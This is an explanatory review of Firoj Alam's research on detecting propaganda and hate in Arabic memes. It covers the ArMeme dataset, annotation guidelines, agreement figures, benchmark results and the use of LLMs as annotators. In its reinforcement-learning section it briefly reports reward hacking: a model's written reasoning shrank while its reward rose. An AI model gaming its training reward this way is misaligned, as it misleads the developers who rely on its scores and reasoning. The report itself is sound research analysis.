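# Firoj Alam's research on propaganda and hate in Arabic memes

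## What is ArMeme, and how were its memes labelled?

ArMeme is a public dataset of 5,725 images from Arabic-language social media. Most are memes, which combine a picture and overlaid text to convey a message. For each image, three annotators decided whether it was a meme and, if so, whether it was propaganda. Researchers use the dataset to train and test software that detects propaganda. Firoj Alam and four co-authors presented it in November 2024 at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language technology, and called it the first resource of its kind for Arabic (Alam, Hasnat and colleagues, 2024, *ArMeme*).

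Alam is a computer scientist at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha. His staff biography, HBKU's *Dr. Firoj Alam*, lists a first degree from BRAC University in Bangladesh, a doctorate from the University of Trento in 2016, and research on disinformation, fact-checking and large language models. Before ArMeme, he had worked on propaganda in Arabic text and English memes. His work on Arabic text included running shared tasks with colleagues. These are competitions in which the organisers release labelled data and score every team's system on the same test set. Alam, Mubarak and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the WANLP 2022 Shared Task on Propaganda Detection in Arabic*, started with 930 tweets from news outlets and noted that there was no earlier work on Arabic. The organisers added news articles in 2023. Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues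 (2024), in *ArAIEval Shared Task*, describe the 2024 edition, which included 3,062 memes from ArMeme.

Before ArMeme, Alam worked on propaganda in English memes. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali, Alam and colleagues, 2021) labelled 950 memes for 22 propaganda techniques, and 71 teams registered for the competition that followed, *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021).

Memes are hard for software to judge because a harmless sentence and a harmless picture can be nasty in combination. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give the example of the line "love the way you smell today" over a photograph of a skunk. Propaganda can work the same way. One of the English memes that Dimitrov and colleagues discuss discredits two Republican politicians by placing a hammer and sickle and the colour red next to them, which associates them with communism.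 Annotators who saw only the text of the 950 memes in that study marked 266 smears, but when they saw the whole memes, they found smears in 602 of them. Many other propaganda techniques appear in the text alone. ArMeme has one label for each meme as a whole and doesn't record whether the label was based on the text, the picture or the combination.

### From 129,498 images to about 6,000

Alam and colleagues chose 19 public groups on Facebook and 22 on Instagram by hand, looking for posts about public figures, celebrities and politics. They took more images from Pinterest and searched Twitter by keyword. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest do not let programs download images in bulk, so someone had to load the pages in a browser before a script could save the images. The team collected 129,498 images in total, 107,307 of them from Instagram.

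People repost the same meme many times, often with small changes, so the team first removed duplicates. A neural network turned each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, with similar images getting similar vectors. The team treated two images as near-duplicates if the Euclidean distance between their vectors was 3.6 or less. It then used optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in an image, and removed images in which the software found no text.

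A small classifier then separated memes from other images. The team had trained it on 2,000 memes and 1,935 other images, and it classified 94.79% of its test set correctly. That is surprisingly accurate for a classifier whose only input was a histogram of 256 grey levels, which counts how many pixels have each brightness. It had no access to the words or to what the picture showed. About 5% of the images that passed this filter and reached the annotators were not memes. It is harder to know how many real memes the filter discarded, because the annotators never saw them.

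The budget for manual work was limited, so the team finished by drawing a random sample of about 6,000 images from what remained.

After filtering, around 18% of the Facebook images and 17% of the Pinterest images ended up in the labelled dataset, but fewer than 3% of the Instagram images did. Only 48 of the 5,369 Twitter images remained, and the annotators judged 38 of those not to be memes. Because ArMeme draws on hand-picked groups and the filtering was uneven, its share of propaganda is not a reliable estimate for Arabic social media at large.

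### The four labels

Each annotator first decided whether an image was a meme, and labelled it "not-meme" if it was not. If it was a meme, the annotator checked whether it met any of the criteria for the label "other". If it met none, the annotator labelled it "propaganda" or "not propaganda".

ArMeme's guidelines count an image as a meme only if it has text laid over it and the text is humorous. They also list typical features, such as film stills with new dialogue or a face whose expression completes the joke. Read strictly, the guidelines limit the propaganda in ArMeme's memes to the humorous kind. A solemn portrait of a leader with a slogan across it would be labelled "not-meme", even if it were propaganda.

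For propaganda, the English guidelines require communication that deliberately misrepresents symbols or entities and appeals to emotion and prejudice, bypassing rational thought, in order to move an audience toward a specific goal. The criterion of bypassing rational thought excludes almost no memes, since the guidelines themselves state that memes naturally lack rational discussion. The label therefore depends mainly on whether the misrepresentation is deliberate and aimed at a specific goal, which are both matters of intent. Annotators had little evidence of intent, because the labelling screen showed the meme and its extracted text without the account that posted it or the discussion around it.

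Dimitrov and colleagues had avoided this problem three years earlier by labelling only techniques. They argued that a meme can contain a propaganda technique without being propaganda, and that judging the whole meme would mean determining its intent. ArMeme instead treats any meme that contains propaganda techniques as propaganda. Both positions are defensible, but the ArMeme label is best read as "at least two of three people thought this meme used propaganda techniques", which is a weaker claim than that somebody made it as propaganda. *ArPoMeme* (Zaghouani, Attia and colleagues, 2026) labels 7,300 Arabic political memes by ideology, based on how the Facebook page that posted each meme describes itself. Annotators therefore don't have to guess the ideology, but this method wouldn't help identify propaganda, since few pages describe themselves as propagandists.

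Alam and colleagues' example of a propaganda meme shows how wide the class is. A therapist asks a husband whether he feels that his wife controls him, and the wife answers for him, "No, I don't feel so." The paper explains that the meme plays on the stereotype of the controlling wife. Most readers would call this a stale joke before they called it propaganda, and it is not obvious what goal it promotes. The "not propaganda" example is a pun on the Arabic words for "different" and "retarded", which differ only in the position of two letters. That joke is arguably more demeaning, but the labels cover only propaganda. The group later studied whether such memes are also hateful.

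The definition of propaganda also varies between documents. In the Arabic version of the guidelines, the message's author either distorts symbols or stirs up emotions or prejudices, while the English version requires both. Under the Arabic wording, a meme that only plays on a prejudice meets this part of the definition, which fits the therapist joke better. The team wrote the guidelines in English and translated them to make the work easier for the annotators, all native Arabic speakers, who presumably followed the Arabic text. Hasanain and colleagues, introducing the competition that reused these memes, define propaganda differently, as presenting only one side of an argument.

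### What "other" leaves out

The "other" label covers memes that are not in Arabic, memes that depend on numbers or figures, and memes that the annotator could not understand because of the dialect or the size of the type. Because there were only three annotators, memes in the regional dialects they knew less well are probably underrepresented in the two main classes.

ArMeme also includes offensive material. Under the English guidelines, annotators label a meme "other" if it relies on nudity or offensive content, unless it targets a famous, political or religious entity. They also exclude memes with explicit nudity or explicitly offensive words, but a note allows memes whose offence is implicit or whose offensive words target social, religious or political groups.

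This affects comparisons of propaganda with offensiveness or hate. The offensive memes left in the two main classes are disproportionately about politicians, celebrities and religion, which are also the natural subjects of propaganda, so some overlap between offence and propaganda is built into the data. The effect cannot be very large, because "other" holds only about 5% of the images, though the paper does not break that figure down by reason. These images remain in the public release under their own label, so another team could sort them.

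The Arabic guidelines define "other" differently. Their first criterion covers memes that rely on cartoon scenes and characters, except those that insult political or famous figures or particular groups and parties. It does not mention nudity or offensive content. The guidelines still exclude memes with obscene words, giving "son of a" followed by asterisks as an example. Their examples of permitted insults, "hypocrite" and "corrupt politician", are much milder than the English exemption would suggest. On a plain reading, a meme that aims an obscenity at a religious group would be kept under the English rules but probably excluded under the Arabic ones. The guidelines do not follow their own rule very strictly, because the meme they use to teach text correction, a step meant only for images in the two main classes, includes the words "you son of a bastard".

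### Who did the labelling, and what they found

Three people, each with at least a bachelor's degree, labelled every image, and each image received the majority label. An in-house expert trained them over several rounds and checked random samples of their work. In a second phase, one annotator corrected the OCR text of the memes in the two main classes, following rules such as leaving out account names and keeping a logo only where the joke depends on it. The "not-meme" and "other" images kept their raw OCR text, so a text model could in principle learn to recognise those two classes by their OCR errors.

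The corrected text was meant to prepare the memes for another round of labelling, which would mark the specific technique used in each. No such labels had been made public by June 2026, when Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) found none for ArMeme and had language models produce them instead, in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*.

The final dataset has 1,388 propaganda memes, 24% of the total. By platform the labels fall as follows.

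| Platform | Not propaganda | Propaganda | Not-meme | Other | Total | Propaganda as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 464 | 332 | 58 | 144 | 998 | 33% |
| Instagram | 2,052 | 637 | 46 | 60 | 2,795 | 23% |
| Pinterest | 1,245 | 414 | 147 | 78 | 1,884 | 22% |
| Twitter | 3 | 5 | 38 | 2 | 48 | 10% |
| All | 3,764 | 1,388 | 289 | 284 | 5,725 | 24% |

(Elsewhere the paper counts 286 "not-meme" and 287 "other" images. The total is the same.)

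Facebook stands out, with a third of its images labelled propaganda. It also supplied half of all the images labelled "other", despite making up only a sixth of the dataset, so excluding those images affects Facebook most. These figures don't establish that Facebook is the more propagandistic platform, because the images come from 19 groups that the researchers selected, and a different 19 might have reversed the order.

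### How far the annotators agreed

Three annotators make three pairs, and on average 75.5% of the pairs gave an image the same label. This flatters them somewhat. About two thirds of the images are "not propaganda", so people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

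Alam and colleagues report a kappa of 0.529, using Fleiss' version for more than two annotators. Observed agreement was 0.755, which implies chance agreement of about 0.48, so the annotators' agreement was a little over halfway from chance to perfect. A kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is conventionally called "moderate".

These figures show roughly how the three annotators voted. The team discarded about 200 images, some 3%, because the annotators disagreed. A majority vote settles every other case, so all three must have chosen different labels for the discarded images. The other 97% were either unanimous, with all three pairs of annotators agreeing, or split two to one, with one pair in three agreeing. For pairs to agree 75.5% of the time overall, about 65% of the images must have been unanimous and about 32% split. So roughly a third of the labels in ArMeme were decided by two votes to one.

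That limits what any model's score can mean. On the images that were kept, two annotators picked at random would agree about 78% of the time, and a single annotator would match the final label about 89% of the time, partly because their own vote helped decide it. A competent new annotator would probably match the label at a rate between those two figures, but nobody has tested this on ArMeme. Kiela and colleagues ran this test on their English hateful memes, and a separate set of trained annotators matched the labels 84.7% of the time. A model that is right on 70% of ArMeme is therefore closer to human performance than it looks, while one that reached 95% would most likely have learned the habits of three particular annotators or some quirk of the data.

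The agreement scores also pool all four labels, including easy distinctions such as telling a meme from a picture of book covers (the paper's example of "not-meme"). Telling propaganda from a joke is harder, and agreement on that distinction, which the dataset was built to capture, may well be lower than 0.529. The paper does not report it separately.

### Reading a score on ArMeme

The public release, QCRI's *ArMeme Dataset*, has 4,007 images for training, 584 for adjusting a model during development and 1,134 for the final test. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on the labelled images. A zero-shot test skips this step and gives the model written instructions but no labelled examples. The models may use the text, the image or both. A fusion model combines the outputs of a text model and an image model, whereas a vision-language model takes in the text and image together and answers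 in text.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor way to compare programs that classify these memes. The test set has 746 "not propaganda" images, 275 "propaganda", 57 "not-meme" and 56 "other". A program that always answers "not propaganda" finds no propaganda but is right on 746 of 1,134 images, an accuracy of 65.8%.

Macro-F1 exposes this. For each class, precision is the share of the model's answers for that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the images in the class that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

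F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program that always answers "not propaganda" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.658 for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.794. Its F1 for each of the other three classes is 0 because it never predicts them. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the four classes, so the program scores 0.794 / 4, or 0.198. Random guessing has a lower accuracy (47.9%) but a higher macro-F1 (0.239), because it correctly labels some images in the rarer classes.

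Alam and colleagues rank their models mainly by weighted F1, which weights each class by its size. A program that always picks the most common label scores 0.522, so a weighted F1 in the 0.60s is less impressive than it sounds. The test set has only 1,134 images, so an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way, which is wider than many of the gaps between the models.

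## How well do models detect propaganda in Arabic memes?

Models still miss much of the propaganda in Arabic memes. On ArMeme's four-label test, the most accurate system in the group's papers labels 76.6% of the images correctly, compared with 65.8% for a program that always answers "not propaganda". The system with the best macro-F1 finds only 42% of the propaganda memes. Both results come from the June 2026 paper by Kmainasi and colleagues. Detection was much better on a two-label test from 2024, where GPT-4o found about two thirds of the propaganda without any training on the task. Differences in task setup may account for part of this gap.

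### The 2024 benchmark

Alam and colleagues tested models on the memes' text, their images, and both together. Their fine-tuned text models included Qarib and AraBERT, which other researchers had pre-trained on Arabic, and mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which cover many languages. Results varied from run to run, so the team trained each of these models ten times and kept the version that did best on the development set. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4 Vision and Gemini 1.5 Flash only instructions.

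| Model | Input | Training | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not propaganda" | none | none | 65.8% | 0.522 | 0.198 |
| Qarib | text | fine-tuned | 69.7% | 0.690 | 0.551 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | text | fine-tuned | 69.9% | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| mBERT | text | fine-tuned | 70.7% | 0.675 | 0.487 |
| AraBERT | text | fine-tuned | 68.8% | 0.666 | 0.511 |
| ResNet50 | image | fine-tuned | 66.0% | 0.637 | 0.434 |
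| GPT-4o | image | zero-shot | 69.3% | 0.634 | 0.305 |
| Fusion model | both | trained on ArMeme | 68.3% | 0.659 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o | both | zero-shot | 65.3% | 0.639 | 0.363 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | both | zero-shot | 51.9% | 0.521 | 0.276 |

Qarib, a model trained on Arabic tweets, came first on both F1 scores. The fusion model, which used the picture as well as the text, scored about the same as AraBERT did on text alone. This is only weak evidence that the picture doesn't help, because the team fine-tuned AraBERT for the text-only test but, for the fusion model, trained only a simple classifier on features from AraBERT and an image network.

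The paper's prose does not always match its table. Alam and colleagues write that every model beat the baselines, but Gemini's weighted F1 is slightly below that of a program that labels every meme "not propaganda", and its accuracy is 14 points lower. They also rank AraBERT second among the fine-tuned text models and say the multilingual models do worse than the Arabic ones. That is true of macro-F1, but on weighted F1, which they use for the ranking, both multilingual models beat AraBERT. ResNet50's weighted F1 is 0.673 in the prose and 0.637 in the table, probably because someone swapped two digits. At 0.637, ResNet50 is level with GPT-4o on images rather than clearly ahead.

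Alam and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models significantly outperform large language models. The text results support this, since Qarib outperforms GPT-4o. The image results are much less clear, because ResNet50 has a higher macro-F1 but GPT-4o has higher accuracy.

### A different result with two labels

A second experiment in the same paper undercuts the general conclusion. It uses the data from the ArAIEval 2024 competition, for which Hasanain and colleagues took 3,062 ArMeme memes labeled "propaganda" or "not propaganda" and left out the other two classes. Of the 607 memes in the test set, 171 are propaganda.

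Nine teams entered the meme task. The best macro-F1 was 0.787 with text alone, 0.711 with the image alone and 0.805 with both. Four teams submitted both text-only and text-and-image systems, and all four scored higher with the image, by 0.018 to 0.079. So the images contain useful information, even though the fusion model in the four-label benchmark gained nothing from them.

Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the images from this dataset without any training examples. It reached an accuracy of 85.2% and a macro-F1 of 0.810, which was 0.005 higher than the best trained system, even though that system also had the extracted text. On 607 memes this is effectively a tie, but it shows that fine-tuned models do not always do better. GPT-4o also scored far higher than the best image-only system, though it had the advantage of being able to read the words in a picture. Results varied widely between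 language models, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 0.645 and Gemini Pro 1.0 only 0.345.

GPT-4o's averages imply that it found roughly 116 of the 171 propaganda memes (68%) and wrongly flagged about 35 of the other 436, which gives an F1 of about 0.72 for propaganda. On the four-label test, its image-only scores imply an F1 for propaganda of at most 0.41. GPT-4o was therefore much worse at recognising propaganda when the two extra labels were available, so the difficulty of those two classes cannot explain the whole gap between the tests.

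The prompt may be part of the reason, though Alam and colleagues do not suggest this. Their four-label prompt described "other" as the category for images that fit none of the other three. Read literally, that leaves the category empty, because every image is either not a meme, a meme with propaganda, or a meme without it. The prompt also didn't define "meme" or "propaganda", or include any of the annotators' criteria for "other". GPT-4o therefore had to guess at these conventions, whereas a fine-tuned model could learn them from about 200 training examples of each small class.

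Models sometimes make serious mistakes with the extra labels. When Kmainasi and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 without asking it to reason, it answered "not-meme" for about 95% of the ArMeme test images and got 7% right. Alam and colleagues don't report how GPT-4o distributed its answers, so readers can't tell whether it made a milder version of the same mistake. The 3,062 memes may also be easier than the rest, since neither paper explains how the organisers chose them from the 5,152 available. Running GPT-4o again with the annotators' guidelines in the prompt would be an inexpensive way to find out.

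Slightly newer models have not done better on the four-label test without training. In the 2026 paper, GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.350 and Fanar-2-Oryx, a model built for Arabic, reached 0.330. The best zero-shot score was 0.388, from Qwen3-VL with instructions to reason step by step. The paper's summary table lists the best as 0.350, apparently because it reports the score of the model with the highest accuracy. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models could do.

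### Did the corrected text give labels away?

The text models may also have benefited from cues unrelated to propaganda. Alam and colleagues had the OCR text corrected only for the two main classes, so leftover errors and account names could help the models identify the "not-meme" and "other" images. Because those two classes make up half of the macro-F1 score, even a weak cue would raise it noticeably.

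Some later results fit this suspicion. In the 2026 paper, text-only models average a macro-F1 of 0.482 on ArMeme and image-only models 0.267, which Kmainasi and colleagues take as a sign that the text is the strongest signal of propaganda. Their best model, which receives the extracted text, finds 58% of the "not-meme" images and 52% of the "other" images but only 42% of the propaganda, although it had nearly five times as many propaganda memes to learn from. But the "not-meme" and "other" images may simply be easier to recognize, since a photograph of book covers does not look much like a meme and a meme in English is easy to tell from one in Arabic.

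Hasanain and colleagues describe the correction differently, writing that manual editing of "the propagandistic memes" followed the OCR step. If only those memes were edited, clean text would be a sign of propaganda even in the two-label competition, and the scores of systems that used the text would be suspect. The ArMeme account is more likely to be right because it is more detailed and gives the team's reasons for correcting only some of the text. Anyone with the dataset could check by running the OCR software again and comparing its output with the released text for each label. GPT-4o's image-only result is unaffected either way because the model did not use the extracted text.

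### Explanations written for a known label

To help content moderators judge whether to trust a model's labels, Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025), in *MemeIntel*, trained a model to explain its labels. ArMeme had no explanations to learn from, so the team gave GPT-4o each image with its correct label and asked it to explain, in up to 100 words, why a human expert had chosen that label. They also instructed it not to change the label. GPT-4o wrote one set of explanations in Arabic and another in English. These, together with explanations for an English dataset of hateful memes, make up the MemeXplain dataset.

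Three people rated each explanation from 1 to 5. The Arabic ratings cover the whole ArMeme test set and the English ones a random sample of 200.

| Explanations | Faithfulness | Clarity | Plausibility | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| English | 3.91 | 4.50 | 3.81 | 4.13 |

These are good scores, but they measure how well GPT-4o argued for a label that the researchers had given it. The raters also saw the label, and under their guidelines they did not have to agree or disagree with it. "Faithfulness" meant how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning behind the label, but ArMeme's annotators never recorded their reasoning, so the raters had nothing to compare the explanation with. The annotators split two to one on roughly a third of ArMeme's labels, and GPT-4o could probably have argued persuasively for the minority label. The study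 would have been stronger if raters had also scored explanations for the wrong label.

The team then trained Llama 3.2, a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, to produce both a label and an explanation. Training a model means reducing its "loss", a measure of its errors, and here the loss has two parts:

total loss = label loss + w × explanation loss

In the first stage w is 0, so the model learns only to classify. In the second stage w is 1, so the model learns both tasks. Kmainasi and colleagues separated the stages because the two tasks can pull the model's parameters in different directions. On ArMeme, training on both tasks from the start gave an accuracy of 68.2% and a macro-F1 of 0.257, while the two-stage method gave 72.1% and 0.536.

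The paper reports a 1.4-percentage-point improvement in accuracy over the previous best on ArMeme, mBERT's 70.7%. This is about 16 more correct answers out of 1,134, which is within the margin of error, and Qarib still has a higher macro-F1, at 0.551. The same team also fine-tuned another vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, on labels alone, and it reached 72.2%. Kmainasi and colleagues warn against this comparison because the training data differ, but readers need it to judge whether explanations improve detection. Better evidence comes from Llama itself, which had an accuracy of 68.0% and a macro-F1 of 0.452 when trained on labels alone. Some of its improvement could still come from the extra training in the second stage.

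Even a good explanation is weak evidence that the model chose its label for the right reasons. The model writes the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the label. It also learned to explain from texts that GPT-4o had written to justify known answers. The explanations can still be useful, for example to an English speaker who needs to know what an Arabic meme is about.

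### Reinforcement learning in 2026

The June 2026 paper by Kmainasi and colleagues describes a system, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Thinking, that writes out its reasoning, then a label and then an explanation.

The team started with ordinary fine-tuning on other models' output. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each listed the propaganda techniques in every meme, and Gemini 3 Pro merged the two lists. On about 150 memes that people also annotated, the chance-corrected agreement between people and models was 0.77. GPT-4.1, again given the correct label, then wrote step-by-step reasoning for the system to imitate.

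Reinforcement learning came next, using a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The system writes 16 answers for the same meme, and a formula gives each answer a reward. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the group and less likely if it is below:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The reward has five weighted parts:

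- 0.35 for following the required format
- 0.35 for the correct label
- 0.12 for wording similar to the reference explanation
- 0.10 for reasoning that reaches a minimum length
- 0.08 for an explanation of about 100 words

The label matters more than you would expect from its weight. Once all 16 answers follow the format, they earn the same credit for it, so the largest possible difference between them comes from the label.

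Kmainasi and colleagues added the reward for longer reasoning because the reasoning otherwise kept getting shorter while the total reward rose. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the system found a shortcut to a high score. It may also mean that the written reasoning contributed little to the choice of label. With the length reward, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.6%, but macro-F1 rose from 0.577 to 0.597.

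The last stage of training used memes without human labels. The team gathered 15,652 more Arabic memes from social media and selected 2,000 that the system answered inconsistently. The team then rewarded the system for answers that matched the majority of its 16 attempts. The results on ArMeme's four-label test were as follows.

| System | Gives explanations | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
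| Llama 3.2, two-stage (2025) | yes | 72.1% | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking, fine-tuning only | yes | 70.3% | 0.54 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | yes | 72.6% | 0.597 |
| The same, with unlabelled memes added | yes | 72.8% | 0.612 |
| Gemma 3 12B, plain classifier | no | 74.8% | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, plain classifier | no | 76.6% | 0.594 |

The full method has the best macro-F1, but two ordinary classifiers score nearly as well and have higher accuracy. The Qwen classifier labels about 43 more test images correctly than the full method. For someone who only needs a label, the classifier is simpler and probably better. Reinforcement learning is more attractive if the explanations are useful, subject to the reservations above.

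The gain from unlabelled memes is very small in absolute terms. The system found 115 of the 275 propaganda memes instead of 110, which raised recall from 40.0% to 41.8%. It also correctly identified two more "not-meme" images and one more "other", but about six fewer "not propaganda" memes. A significance test gave p = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result comes from a single training run.

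It is also doubtful that the machine-made technique labels helped in the end. They raised macro-F1 from 0.43 to 0.51 during fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, however, the version with technique labels scored 0.557 in the paper's table, while the version with only labels and explanations scored 0.579. In the paper's text, the higher score is attributed to the version with technique labels, so either the text or the table is wrong.

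Even the full method misses 160 of the 275 propaganda memes, so a moderator who relied on it would overlook more than half of them. Some of the missed memes will be ones the annotators disagreed about.

### One model for many kinds of meme

The systems above learned from one dataset at a time. In *MemeLens*, Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues (2026) trained a single Qwen3-VL model on 38 public meme datasets in nine languages, covering tasks such as hate, propaganda and sarcasm. Averaged over the languages, it had a macro-F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.644 for separate Qwen3-VL classifiers, one for each dataset.

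Arabic was an exception. The single model scored 0.613 on the Arabic datasets, while the separate classifiers scored 0.666, the largest advantage for separate training in any of the nine languages. Models that used only the text scored 0.533, and those that used only the image scored 0.490. These scores are not comparable with the ArMeme scores above because they are averages over several Arabic datasets and the team converted most tasks to a choice between two labels.

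MemeLens also compares fine-tuned models with large language models. Across the whole collection, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning had a macro-F1 of 0.533, higher than small fine-tuned models that saw only the text (0.460) or only the image (0.472), but lower than the separate fine-tuned Qwen3-VL classifiers (0.580). The 2024 comparison on ArMeme set small fine-tuned models against large models without fine-tuning, so it could not separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Shahroor and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model without fine-tuning, and it scored 0.482, so fine-tuning clearly helped at that size.

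## Are propagandistic memes also hateful?

Most propagandistic memes are not hateful, although they are hateful somewhat more often than other memes. In a test set of 606 Arabic memes, a human annotator judged 56 of the 171 propaganda memes to be hateful, about a third, and 98 of the other 435, a little under a quarter.

In *Propaganda to Hate*, Alam, Biswas and colleagues (2024) added hate labels to the memes of the ArAIEval competition, which were already labelled for propaganda. They presented the paper in December 2024 at WISE, a web information systems conference in Doha. Alam and colleagues had listed hate labels as future work in their ArMeme paper, but Firoj Alam is the only author of both papers.

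### Language models as annotators

The study also tested language models as a cheap replacement for human annotators. It followed a procedure the group had used with people, in which three annotators work independently and a consolidator settles their disagreements. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each given the memes with instructions but no examples. Each model labelled a meme as hateful or not, then assigned a type, such as mocking or slurs for a hateful meme and humour or sarcasm for a harmless one. GPT-4o was then given all three answers and made the final decision. The paper calls this a "multi-agent" approach, though the models never discussed a meme with each other.

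As a check, one person with experience of similar work labelled the test set. Agreement, measured by kappa, was as follows.

| Annotator | Kappa with the human | Kappa with the consolidator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.405 | 0.701 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.300 | 0.236 |
| GPT-4o | 0.233 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4o as consolidator | 0.300 | n/a |

The consolidator mostly repeated GPT-4o's own first answers, and GPT-4o agreed least with the human, so Claude alone did better than the whole procedure. Alam and colleagues don't report results for the obvious alternative, a simple majority vote of the three models.

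They therefore used Claude alone to label the 2,143 training memes and 312 development memes. One passage of the paper still attributes the labels to the full procedure, but a later passage and the table of labels both name Claude. Claude's agreement score of 0.405 was the best of the four options, but still low. The paper calls it "fair" in one place and "moderate" in another, and it sits on the conventional border between the two. There was no second human annotator, so it is unknown how well one would have done.

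The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. They define a hateful meme as an attack on people for a protected characteristic such as religion or sex, and a non-hateful one as light-hearted content that does not offend or target anyone. A crude insult aimed at a politician fits neither definition, but an annotator might count it as hate because the instructions also say that a hateful meme can attack "individuals, organizations or entities". The later guidelines in *AHA-Memes* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) class an insult as hateful only if it targets a protected group. In *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2025) told their model to flag political content that blames or dehumanises a people, but not criticism of leaders or governments.

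That distinction is also the simplest reason most propaganda memes are not hateful. Much political propaganda attacks leaders or parties, which are not protected groups.

### How strong is the link?

The abstract of *Propaganda to Hate* reports an association between propaganda and hate. The paper's only evidence is that 56 of 171 propagandistic memes were hateful, which it gives as 30% (the correct figure is 32.7%). This shows an association only if the rate is lower among the other memes. The paper does not report that rate, but the published totals are enough to calculate it. The annotator found 154 hateful memes in the test set, so 98 of them (154 − 56) were not propaganda.

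| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 56 | 115 | 171 | 32.7% |
| Not propaganda | 98 | 337 | 435 | 22.5% |
| All | 154 | 452 | 606 | 25.4% |

If propaganda and hate were unrelated, about 43 of the propaganda memes would be hateful, so the excess is about a dozen memes. The odds ratio compares the odds of hate in the two groups:

odds ratio = (56 / 115) / (98 / 337) ≈ 1.67

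The phi coefficient is the correlation between two yes-or-no labels, where 0 means no relation:

φ = (56 × 337 − 115 × 98) / √(171 × 435 × 154 × 452) ≈ 0.11

Propaganda and hate are linked in these memes, but only weakly. Someone who used propaganda as a warning sign for hate would catch 56 of the 154 hateful memes and be wrong about two times in three.

The odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.5. If there were no link, one this strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred samples. The result also depends on the paper's loose rounding. If 30% were right and the count of 56 wrong, there would be 51 hateful propaganda memes, the odds ratio would drop to 1.37, and the interval would include 1, the value for no link. The count is more likely to be right, since 30% and 70% look like round figures.

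A smaller discrepancy makes no difference. The test set that Hasanain and colleagues describe had one more meme than the 606 with hate labels. The public release, QCRI's *Prop2Hate-Meme*, has 170 propaganda memes, so the missing meme was evidently propaganda. Using 170 propaganda memes and 436 others, instead of 171 and 435, gives an odds ratio of 1.69.

### What could distort it

One person decided every hate label in the table. Random mistakes in those labels, or in the propaganda labels, would make the correlation between propaganda and hate look weaker than it is. The usual correction divides the correlation by the reliability of the labels. If both sets of labels had a reliability of only 0.529, the kappa for ArMeme's annotators, φ would rise to about 0.2, which is still weak.

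Consistent leanings are harder to correct for. An annotator who counted insults to politicians as hate would have inflated the overlap, since those memes are often propaganda. Seeing the propaganda labels might also have inflated it, and the paper does not say whether the annotator could see them. ArMeme counts appeals to prejudice towards propaganda, and the hate instructions count ridicule of a group as hate, so a joke about controlling wives could get both labels for the same stereotype. Part of the association may therefore come from overlapping definitions.

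The selection of memes also affects the link between propaganda and hate. The ArAIEval memes exclude ArMeme's "other" class, which removes some offensive memes but keeps most of those about public figures, politics or religion. The offensive memes that remain are likely to be both propagandistic and hateful, which would strengthen the link. But some of the removed memes may also have been hateful propaganda, and excluding them would weaken it.

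The size of the "other" class roughly limits how much this selection could matter. ArMeme has about one "other" image for every 18 memes in the two main classes, so about 34 would be missing from a test set of this size. Restoring them would lower the odds ratio to 1.24 if all 34 were hateful but not propaganda, and raise it to 2.7 if all were hateful propaganda. Both cases are extreme, because annotators also used "other" for memes that were illegible or not in Arabic. The selection could easily change the strength of the link between propaganda and hate, but it is unlikely to have created the link.

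A larger check would take very little work. QCRI's release has both labels for all 2,143 training memes, though Claude assigned the hate labels. Kmainasi and colleagues released about 66,000 more memes, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 580 hateful and 1,922 propagandistic. Neither release includes a count of memes with both labels, but about 17 in the larger collection would have both by chance. A higher number might not reflect a real overlap, because Gemini assigned both labels in a single answer and might associate the two, even though it was told that a meme can be either without the other.

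### Claude found much less hate than the human did

Claude labelled 212 of the 2,143 training memes (9.9%) as hateful, while the human annotator labelled 25.4% of the test memes as hateful. Both sets come from the same collection, and propaganda makes up 28% of each. (*Propaganda to Hate* and the ArAIEval paper both give 40% in their prose, but the counts contradict this.) The gap is far too wide to come from an unlucky split, so it must come from a difference between the annotators rather than the memes.

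If Claude also flagged 9.9% of the test memes as hateful, its kappa of 0.405 implies that it found about 52 of the 154 memes the human annotator labeled hateful, and that the annotator agreed with roughly seven in eight of its flags. Most of its errors would then be hateful memes it missed. If hateful memes were as common in the training set as the annotator found them in the test set, the training set would contain about 545, so the annotator would probably have rejected more than 300 of its "not hateful" labels.

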